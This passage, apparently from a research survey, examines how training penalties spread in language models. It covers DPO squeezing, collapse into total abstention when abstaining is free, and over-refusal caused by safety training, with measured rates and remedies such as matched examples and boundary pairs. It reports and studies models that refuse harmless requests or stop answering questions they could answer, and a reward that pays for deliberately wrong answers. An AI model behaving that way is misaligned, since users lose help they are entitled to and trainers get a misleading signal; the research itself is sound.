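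Their counterintuitive remedy was to first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a normally trained one 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also traces squeezing to "easy negatives" in models that handle both images and text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO pushes answers down too, so it could also be affected.

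### Why training on wrong answers alone can still work

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which models trained only on their wrong answers got better at mathematics. The larger of their two models solved 63.2% of the problems in a standard test at the first attempt before training and 75.7% afterwards. PPO, which also used the correct answers, reached 76.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.9% both before and after training on wrong answers, while one trained only on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Training on wrong answers also kept the variety of the model's answers close to its original level.

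The mathematics behind the two results is nearly the same, and they differ mainly in which answers get penalized. Zhu and colleagues penalized answers that the model had just produced, which are mostly answers to which it assigns high probability, as in the right half of the table. Ren and Sutherland give this as a reason why training on a model's own answers tends to work better. Squeezing can still happen, because a model sometimes samples an unlikely answer, but the harmful updates are less frequent.

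The kind of mistake may also matter. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

Predicting a whole training run from a single update is also risky. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took answers from fully trained models and checked whether the penalties during training had pushed toward those answers or away from them. When training consisted only of penalties, they pushed steadily toward the final answers. In PPO and GRPO, which combine penalties with rewards, the penalties did not push steadily toward the final answers but worked against the rewards, which is consistent with preserving alternative answers. So squeezing describes what one penalty does on its own, and rewards for good answers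 can change where the model ends up.

Zhu and colleagues' result has limits. Both of their models came from the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics, so the next most likely answer was often a good one. Performance also began to decline after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone, though adding the correct answers back at a tenth of the usual weight prevented the decline.

Zhu and colleagues' models also couldn't avoid the penalty by refusing, because a refusal scored −1. Suppose it scored 0 instead, and the trainer still used only penalized answers. Training would then not directly make refusals less likely, and on problems the model couldn't yet solve, refusing would be the only way to avoid the penalty. Zhu and colleagues see a benefit in the fact that their training stops changing a model once it makes no more mistakes, because this protects what the model has learned.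 But a model that refused every problem would also make no mistakes, so the training would leave it that way. GRPO would get stuck there too, because if every sampled attempt is a refusal, they all score the same and their advantages are 0. This follows from the formulas, but none of these experiments tested it.

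## Do models stop answering when wrong answers are penalized and abstaining is free?

Zhu and colleagues' models lost a point for refusing, just as they did for a wrong answer. Many developers instead make one kind of refusal free, because they would rather have a model say "I don't know" than make something up. This is *abstention*. (Refusing a request because it seems harmful is a separate matter.)

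The usual scoring rule gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where the trainer chooses λ. Kalai and colleagues argued for such rules in 2025. They said models make things up partly because most tests score a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. Its expected score for answering is

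q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if q is above λ/(1 + λ). C. K. Chow worked out this kind of threshold in 1970. The threshold is 50% if λ is 1 and about 82% if λ is 4.5. Answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time gains 0.4 points on average if λ is 1, but loses 0.65 points if λ is 4.5.

When λ is 10, this setup matches the room example, with answering in place of entering. But a model receives many different questions, and ideally it would answer the easy ones and skip the hard ones.

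### Why training can miss the threshold

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that under certain conditions training pushes a model toward abstaining on everything. In their analysis, a score v determines the probability p of answering through a logistic function. Each training step changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ + β(v₀ − v)]

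The terms with λ are the expected score for answering. The last term is the pull of the KL anchor, where v₀ is the value of v before training and β is the anchor's strength.

If every question had its own v, a model with a weak anchor would learn to answer the questions above the threshold and skip those below it. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so a training step that makes it less likely to answer one question can make it less likely to answer others.

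Suppose four-fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model gets 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right. If λ is 4.5, answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains about 0.7. In the extreme case where a single v applies to every question, answering loses about 2.4 points on average, so the model answers less and less often, even when the question is easy.

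The anchor is supposed to prevent such drift, but the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the anchor's pull and the effect of the reward. The table shows both effects for this example, where β is 0.001 and the model answered 88% of the time before training.

| Probability of answering | Push toward abstaining | Anchor's pull toward answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
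| 1% | 0.023 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.000009 |

The anchor is far too weak at every stage to keep the model answering, and it gets weaker as the model answers less. Che and colleagues estimate that even if β were ten times larger, the anchor would balance the push toward abstaining only when the model answered about once in ten trillion opportunities. An anchor that measured the same divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering more often, but developers don't normally use it.

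The push toward abstaining also fades, so the model gets stuck near total abstention. An abstention scores 0 whatever the question, so a model that almost never answers gets almost no information about which questions it could have answered. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the model never did badly on the easy questions. In the full analysis, v can vary somewhat with the model's confidence, so the model can in principle eventually learn which questions are worth answering, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how much it has to relearn.

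A trainer who watches only the average reward could easily miss the problem. In the example above, the average rises from about −2.1 toward 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like steady improvement.

GRPO adds another distortion because its standard form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight attempts with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 100, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. One correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns as if λ were 1, so the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. If the trainer set λ at 4.5 to discourage answers less than 82% likely to be right, GRPO would still encourage those above 50%.

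### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short factual questions from two public collections. Before training, the model got 15–35% right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% right on the rest. The threshold was 82%. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read off its exact probability of answering. They trained all of the model's parameters with a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't cause a collapse.

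They then measured the effect on 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, sampling 256 answers per question, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training, so it would have made sense to keep answering nearly all of the questions.

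As a control, the researchers repeated each run with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. They kept the KL anchor on those questions and left the easy ones unchanged. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, so the rewards and penalties on hard questions caused the collapse on easy ones. The control makes this unusually strong evidence of sideways spread, because the penalties affected behavior on questions that rarely led to penalties.

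The measured gradients also showed these forces fading. At the end of training, the reward's gradient was exactly 0 on a fixed set of test questions, and the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's gradient at the same step was 108.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also nearly stopped answering but later partly recovered. It abstained more from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could get right when it had the option to abstain. By step 10 it had nearly stopped answering, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 the median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still skipped many questions it could answer. In the control, the same model was answering 93% of the time within ten steps.

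This recovery rules out calling the collapse permanent in general, although few developers would wait 6,000 steps for a model to start talking again. It was also a single run. The other limits concern how far the result applies:

- The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, as their theory requires.
- The model chose between answering and abstaining with a single token. In ordinary use a model can hedge, answer in part, or start reasoning before it gives up, and the researchers did not test such free-form refusals.
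- Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and all the questions were short factual ones.

### Other models that gave up

Similar collapses have occurred in less artificial training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a collection of factual questions, with λ at 1. Before training, the model got 39% of the questions right and 55% wrong. With GRPO and a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question. All the attempts then scored 0, so learning stopped.

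Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where the abstentions always score above average. Early in training, these groups greatly outnumbered the other groups that affect how often the model abstains. With larger batches, the number of correct answers fell early on, but the model didn't stop answering entirely.

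The remedy was to strengthen the model's answering before calibrating its abstention. In the first stage, half of the questions used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer had no effect on training. The second stage rewarded abstention only if none of the sampled answers to a question was correct. The model ended up with 43% right, 41% abstentions and 17% wrong. But when the first stage used the 1-or-0 reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned it, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

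Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining and kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2.

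| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstentions, 2B model | Abstentions, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, with no option to abstain, the 2B model got 46.8% right and the 4B model 67.5%. The 2B model mostly stopped answering in exactly the rows where its average accuracy was too low for answering every question to score better than abstaining. The 4B model was above that threshold in every row and never collapsed into abstaining. Jha and colleagues did not set out to test this condition, and they used only about 100 test questions, but the pattern matches what Che and colleagues' theory predicts.

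Even the 2B model was partly selective about when it abstained. With abstaining worth 0, it got 15% of the questions right and 6% wrong, so most of its answers were right. But it had also stopped giving about two-thirds of its correct answers.

The most extreme result comes from agents that search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small reward for refusing, so a wrong answer scored worse than a refusal even though no score was negative. When training started from a general-purpose model, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing produced an agent that refused 99.9% of the time. With that reward, refusing scores better on average only if the chance of being right is below 5%, yet the same training with no reward for refusing produced an agent that was right 49% of the time.

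An agent that first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model was already right 53% of the time before reinforcement learning, and it did not collapse. It refused 24% of the time when refusing earned 0.2, and 44% when refusing earned 0.8. These runs differ in more than skill, since the imitated searches also showed the agent how to keep searching. Still, the contrast fits the general pattern that learners that fail often at the start are the most likely to opt out.

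### Improving before giving up

A learner can also escape by improving fast enough. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, where it initially got about 70% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when λ is about 2.3. With λ slightly above that, at about 2.9, the model kept answering. With λ at about 9, answering is worthwhile on any problem the model has more than a 90% chance of getting right. That should have left it plenty of easy problems, but it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs.

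They describe training as a race between the model's rising accuracy and its falling rate of attempts. Training rewards only correct answers, so the model becomes more accurate as long as it keeps trying. If, before it stops trying, it becomes accurate enough that answering scores higher on average than abstaining, it starts answering more often again.

The best evidence for this comes from a related logic task, in which the safe option was an unchecked claim rather than an abstention. In the control runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, at the untrained model's success rate. These runs began with the same expected reward as the others, but improving did not increase it. In the nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed, while five of the runs with real checking survived. The race between improving and learning to avoid attempts could also explain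 an earlier result by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), whose model abstained too much only temporarily under one penalty but stopped answering entirely under a harsher one.

### Models that learned when to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the same rewards that trapped Gao and colleagues' model, but their model learned to abstain selectively. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The model abstained on 84.5% of the hardest questions, which almost no method got right.

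The model's caution did not carry over to grade-school math problems, where it abstained only 2.7% of the time and got slightly more right than before. Its abstention rate on CRAG questions also rose gradually with the reward for abstaining, from 15% when abstaining lost half a point to 24% when it scored zero and 34% when it earned half a point. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards on CRAG questions for 20 steps, also without a collapse. Its batch size was 64, so a small batch does not cause the collapse by itself.

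In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to abstain selectively, using a reward that seems even more likely to cause a collapse into abstaining on everything. Another model compared each response with retrieved web pages, and the response earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted them and 0 otherwise. An abstention therefore earned as much as a correct answer, which made abstaining on everything the safest policy.

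Qwen3-8B didn't do that. The table shows its results on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts.

| Result on PopQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% |

After training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. It lost few correct answers and showed no measurable loss of knowledge.

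### What separates collapse from selective abstention

The most important difference is probably whether the model loses points by answering everything. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model was right slightly more often than wrong, so with λ at 1 it had no general incentive to stop answering. Che and colleagues give the same explanation and note that retrieved documents or carefully chosen questions can keep a model's accuracy above the threshold. They add that GRPO's distortion makes no difference if λ is already 1.

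This theory may not explain everything. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong more often than right when Wei and colleagues tested it without documents. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got three-quarters of those right. The theory would predict a worse result if the training questions were similar to the test questions.

Chen and colleagues' experiment also differed in using ordinary user requests, many of which called for long answers, so the model had no single token it could use to give up. They also stopped training if performance on any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, which would have caught a collapse early. Unlike in Che and colleagues' theory, the KL anchor appears to have helped. In one comparison, a model with a weak anchor earned its reward by writing short, uninformative answers, and a stronger anchor prevented this. The anchor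 may work better against a gradual change in writing style than against a yes-or-no choice, but nobody has tested that directly.

So free abstention doesn't generally make a model stop answering. That outcome is most likely when the questions are too hard for the model and the penalty is large, which is a plausible combination. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Newer models know more, but developers also tend to train on questions that their models still get wrong.

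### Training a confidence report instead

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer applies the threshold only after training, withholding any answer whose confidence falls below it.

The score for a reported confidence c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. This is a form of the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, reporting 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, reporting 0.9 scores 0.43, and reporting 0 scores 0.70. A model that reports 0 for everything therefore still gets a training signal to change, whereas one that abstains on everything gets none.

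The Brier score alone would also give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. The trainer therefore has to add a reward of more than 1 point for each correct answer, so that answering correctly always scores higher. Che and colleagues added 2 points.

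Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained this way on the same mix of questions. At the start, its reported confidence cleared the 82% threshold on only 47% of the easy questions. After training, it did so on 78–81%, and accuracy had risen from 43% to 69%. The 7B model cleared the threshold on 98% of the easy questions after training, with 94% accuracy. The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given, mainly because its confidence estimates were poor.

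Applying the threshold during training brings the problem back, even with the Brier score. In a simulation where every report below a threshold of 0.75 got the same score, reported confidence started too high, fell to 0.7499 and stayed there, because below the threshold the learner got no signal about whether its report was accurate.

The method still needs testing on models that state their confidence in words, as they would in ordinary use. Here, a small added component read confidence from the models' internal activations. Other work has found that the confidence models express in words tracks how committed they are to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. The method also requires the model to attempt everything during training. This is harmless for trivia, but a coding agent working on databases would have to train in a sandbox where its mistakes did no damage.

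## Does safety training make models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

Developers also train models not to help with harmful requests, and a model can satisfy this training most easily by refusing. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request as if it were harmful. It differs from abstaining on a doubtful question because the model may know the answer. When over-refusal comes from training on harmful requests, it is a form of sideways spread, since the harmless request only resembles the ones the trainer wanted refused. But much safety training has the model imitate example refusals, so over-refusal is not by itself evidence that a penalty has spread.

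### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones alone. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Researchers often use its hard subset of 1,319 prompts, which even strong models have trouble answering. A high refusal rate on that subset is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary requests, since few of them resemble harmful ones so closely.

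Developers mostly describe over-refusal in their 2026 models as rare. In June, Anthropic reported very low rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5's rate among the lowest of any recent model. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports few "unjustified refusals", much like the previous version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. Each company uses its own prompts, so these reports can't show which developer has the lowest rate.

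An average refusal rate could hide exceptions for particular subjects and users. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that screen requests, and these can block far too many harmless requests even if the model itself has learned to tell them from harmful ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and Artificial Analysis saw the system pass about 8% of its tasks to an older model. Classifiers caused these refusals. In its report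 on Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers will still block some benign uses out of caution, though fewer than when Fable 5 launched.

### Removing the harm from harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusal spreads from the requests used in training. They had GPT-4o take harmful requests that safety training pairs with refusals and remove the harm while keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the harmless version, they tried again. They call what remains a *refusal trigger*, because a model may have learned to refuse requests that mention a filing cabinet as well as requests that involve theft.

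They then had GPT-4o reword each trigger in three steps, each farther from the original. The closest version kept all the people, objects and actions but changed the words. The next could drop one detail, and the farthest could drop several. In the filing-cabinet example, the farthest version was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests. The model was trained either on refusals alone or on a mix that gave 20% of the weight to refusals and 80% to helpful answers to harmless requests.

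| Version of the request | Before training | After training on refusals and helpful answers | After training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

When the training data included helpful answers, the pattern of refusals looked like the generalization gradients researchers have measured in animals. Refusals fell when the content of a request changed, but changing only the wording made almost no difference, so the model was probably not recognizing particular phrases. Without any helpful answers in the training data, the model refused almost everything, and the gradient nearly disappeared.

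The researchers repeated the test on Llama 2, training it on refusals that came after a short, agreeable opening, which teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. It then refused 67% of the closest requests and 32% of the farthest, compared with 22% and 3% before this training. Refusals therefore rose by 45 percentage points for the closest requests and 29 points for the farthest, a smaller gap than the final rates suggest.

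Dropping details also makes a request vaguer, and a vague request may be easier to answer safely, so we can't conclude from the rewordings that similarity alone caused the decline. Xue and colleagues also compared the model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers it computes while reading a request. They took harmless questions from a general collection called Koala and, for each question, found the refusal triggers with the most similar hidden states. The questions that a trained Llama 2 refused were closer to those triggers than the ones it answered, whether the researchers used the nearest 5 triggers or 20. This fits the idea that refusal spreads to requests that a model represents similarly, although it is only a correlation.

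*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes that models refuse harmless requests because a training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also changes responses to other prompts, with larger changes for those the model treats as similar. This helps the model learn to refuse other harmful requests, but a harmless request that looks harmful may be almost as similar. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, its tendency to refuse harmless prompts rose early in training.

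Refusals may also spread to harmless requests through the opening words of an answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few words of answers from Olmo-3-7B, a model trained to predict text but not given safety training. When the model had to begin with "I'm sorry", it refused harmful and harmless XSTest prompts alike, including one about stopping a Python process. A particular opening with "Okay" made it more selective. If fine-tuning on refusals mainly makes a model more likely to begin with an apology, it could therefore cause refusals to all sorts of requests, but Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of fine-tuning.

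### Why 248 examples can work better than 22,000

For the usual form of training, Xue and colleagues took about 22,000 helpful examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Even with these examples, training raised their Llama 3 model's refusal rate on a common test of grade-school mathematics problems from 0% to 96%. When the researchers replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 helpful answers to requests based on the refusal triggers, the rate after training was about 1%.

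The same change reduced refusals of database-query tasks from 99% to 5%. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because words such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" can signal an attack in one context and ordinary database work in another. A coding agent that has seen these words mainly in requests it must refuse could turn down a harmless request to drop a temporary table. Matched examples show the agent that the words alone aren't a reason to refuse.

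Resemblance to harmful requests does not easily explain why the model refused mathematics, though. The 248 matched requests were not mathematics problems, so they didn't simply teach the model to answer those. The refusal examples may have differed in style from the Alpaca examples, and the model could have learned to answer requests that looked like Alpaca and refuse the rest. With matched examples, style would no longer separate the two groups, so the model would have to use the harm itself as its cue. In the terms of animal learning, Alpaca would have taught the model to discriminate by the wrong cue, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

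The examples have to match quite closely. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on helpful answers to versions of the triggers that could be missing one detail, it refused 55% of the Koala questions, compared with 21% when they used the original triggers. A model trained on versions that could be missing several details refused 60%, slightly more than with Alpaca.

Even with the best matched examples, the model still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 17% before training. It also complied with 8% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test, up from 1% with Alpaca. A second model, based on Qwen2.5, showed the same general pattern but refused only 30% of the mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca, so the first model's 96% does not hold for all models.

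These numbers have two limitations. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss polite evasions and count partly helpful answers as refusals. Their Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were also "uncensored" versions, from which other people had already removed most refusals. Training such models to refuse again may not have the same effects as training ordinary ones, although the Llama 2 model was not uncensored and showed a similar problem.

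### Penalties without examples of refusal

The results so far come from models trained to imitate refusals. Xue and colleagues also trained the uncensored Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning, using an automatic rule to check whether its answers were harmful. The model had to learn to avoid harmful answers without example refusals to imitate, but it already refused about 14% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before training.

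The table compares this with imitation. The percentages are refusals of harmless requests.

| Test | Before training | Imitation, general examples | Reinforcement learning, general examples | Reinforcement learning, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| General questions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 7% | 4% |
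| Harmless prompts that mirror harmful ones (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench's hard prompts | 17% | 100% | 98% | 57% |

Reinforcement learning with general examples barely changed how the model handled mathematics, database queries and ordinary questions, but it made the model refuse nearly all of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful. Matched examples reduced these refusals, but the model then complied with 25% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests instead of 8%.

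Reinforcement learning may have had a narrower effect because it makes refusal more likely only where the model's refusals get more reward than its other answers. Imitation makes refusal more likely whether or not the model would otherwise have done something harmful. But the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the KL anchor used in reinforcement learning, and each result in the table comes from one model.

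*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a cleaner test of what happens when refusal is not penalized. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, using only harmful prompts. An answer scored 1 if a classifier judged both it and the reasoning behind it safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scored 1, and training favored it over an unsafe answer. The training included no example refusals for the model to copy.

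On a test with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The report doesn't give a separate rate for the harmless prompts, but refusing every harmful prompt would account for only 90.5% of the test, so the model must have refused at least about 134 of the harmless ones, or about 64%. Its scores in mathematics, programming and science hardly changed, which matches Xue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning did not spread refusal to unrelated tasks.

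The researchers then trained the same model with a reward that also discouraged refusing. A safe, helpful answer kept the score it got from a model that rates helpfulness. A refusal could score no higher than −5, and an unsafe answer no higher than −10. The reward still favored refusing over doing harm, but a safe answer could score higher than either.

| Result on the mixed test | Before training | Reward for safety alone | Reward for safety and helpfulness |
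|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Safe answers, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers, according to a larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |

This comparison is strong evidence that the penalty for refusing matters, because the model and the training prompts were the same. But the new reward also added a helpfulness score, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The model was also less safe according to the larger judge, which rated about one answer in seven unsafe, a problem barely visible in WildGuard's figures.

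Other researchers now add harmless prompts to reinforcement learning as a precaution. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, did so to keep their model from collapsing into strict refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also recommends ambiguous prompts. It reports that separate rewards for safety and helpfulness balanced the two better than a single preference score did. These methods give a model no extra reward for refusing a harmless request, which encourages it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

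Kim and Kumar also found that rewards given on harmful prompts affected how their model responded to ordinary ones. They wanted the model to consider harmful interpretations of a request before giving a safe answer, because models that avoid such thoughts may refuse at the first sign of danger. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for harmful reasoning and for a safe answer after it. When both rewards applied to the whole response, the model's reasoning also became more harmful on ordinary instructions, and its answers to them became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards prevented this. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusal among the open models of its size that they tested.

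### Training toward refusal can make a model refuse less

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of over-refusal in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they used preference training, including DPO, to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Ren and Sutherland also found that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmful when the lost probability shifts to worse answers.

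Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. The model processed "No" and "Never" similarly, so making "Never" less likely also made "No" less likely. Something comparable can happen when both answers in a preference pair are refusals and the trainer prefers one for its wording. Penalizing the rejected refusal can make the preferred one less likely too, and compliance more likely.

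Razin and colleagues developed a score to find the pairs that cause the problem. It adds up the model's hidden states over the tokens of each answer, giving one total for the preferred answer, H⁺, and another for the rejected answer, H⁻. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The dot product on the left is large when the totals point in a similar direction, and the term on the right subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's total. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than the common remedy of adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

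This is still sideways spread, but between answers instead of requests, since a penalty on one refusal reduced other refusals. It differs from the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described, in which probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. Whether a penalty makes a model more or less willing to refuse therefore depends partly on which answers the trainer penalizes, not just on whether the trainer wants more refusals.

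### From one topic to others

A developer may want a model to refuse only within one subject. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a civics tutor that should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of harmful political requests, with no examples of helpful answers.

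The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%. It also became much safer on subjects outside its training, with the average share of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests falling from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 5 (2%) to 185 (74%). Those prompts mostly test whether a model overreacts to dangerous-sounding language rather than whether it recognizes political manipulation.

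Training a model to refuse requests on one topic can also make it refuse requests on others, with both benefits and drawbacks. A developer who checked only harmful requests would have concluded that the political training had made the model very safe in general. The experiment does not show whether the model also refused requests that were neither political nor dangerous-sounding, such as math problems. Because the model was trained to imitate refusals, the experiment also does not show that the effects of a penalty in one subject would spread to others to the same extent.

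Safety training can also interact with training to abstain when a model lacks knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports fine-tuning models for both purposes, one after the other. When safety came first, the models often refused for safety reasons, but they lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. When knowledge came first, the models learned both kinds of refusal without these losses. The same data can therefore cause a narrow or broad change depending on the training order, so it is harder to predict from the data alone how far refusal will spread.

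Some evidence suggests that models represent a request's topic separately from the reason for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that steered Gemma-2-9B into refusing by adding a pattern of activity inside the model. Each pattern came from 32 prompts that called for a particular kind of refusal. When researchers rewrote the prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, such as one based on the model's abilities instead of safety, the steered model still refused in almost every case but tended to give a different reason. This suggests that a model can in principle learn to refuse requests for manipulation without refusing political requests in general, but training may not teach it the difference if every political example ends in a refusal.

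### Boundary pairs

To address this, López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model on *boundary pairs*, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. They generated both from an existing harmful training request, paraphrasing it for the harmful half of the pair. For example, a request for propaganda about an election might be paired with a factual question about how that election works. Because both requests share a topic, the model can't use the topic to decide which one to refuse.

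In the main comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to the training data. They fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests and used a KL anchor for harmless ones, then tested it on 1,539 new pairs.

| Requests in the new pairs | Refused without harmless counterparts | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% (507 requests) | 4.2% (64 requests) |
| Harmful | 91.9% (1,414 requests) | 87.7% (1,350 requests) |

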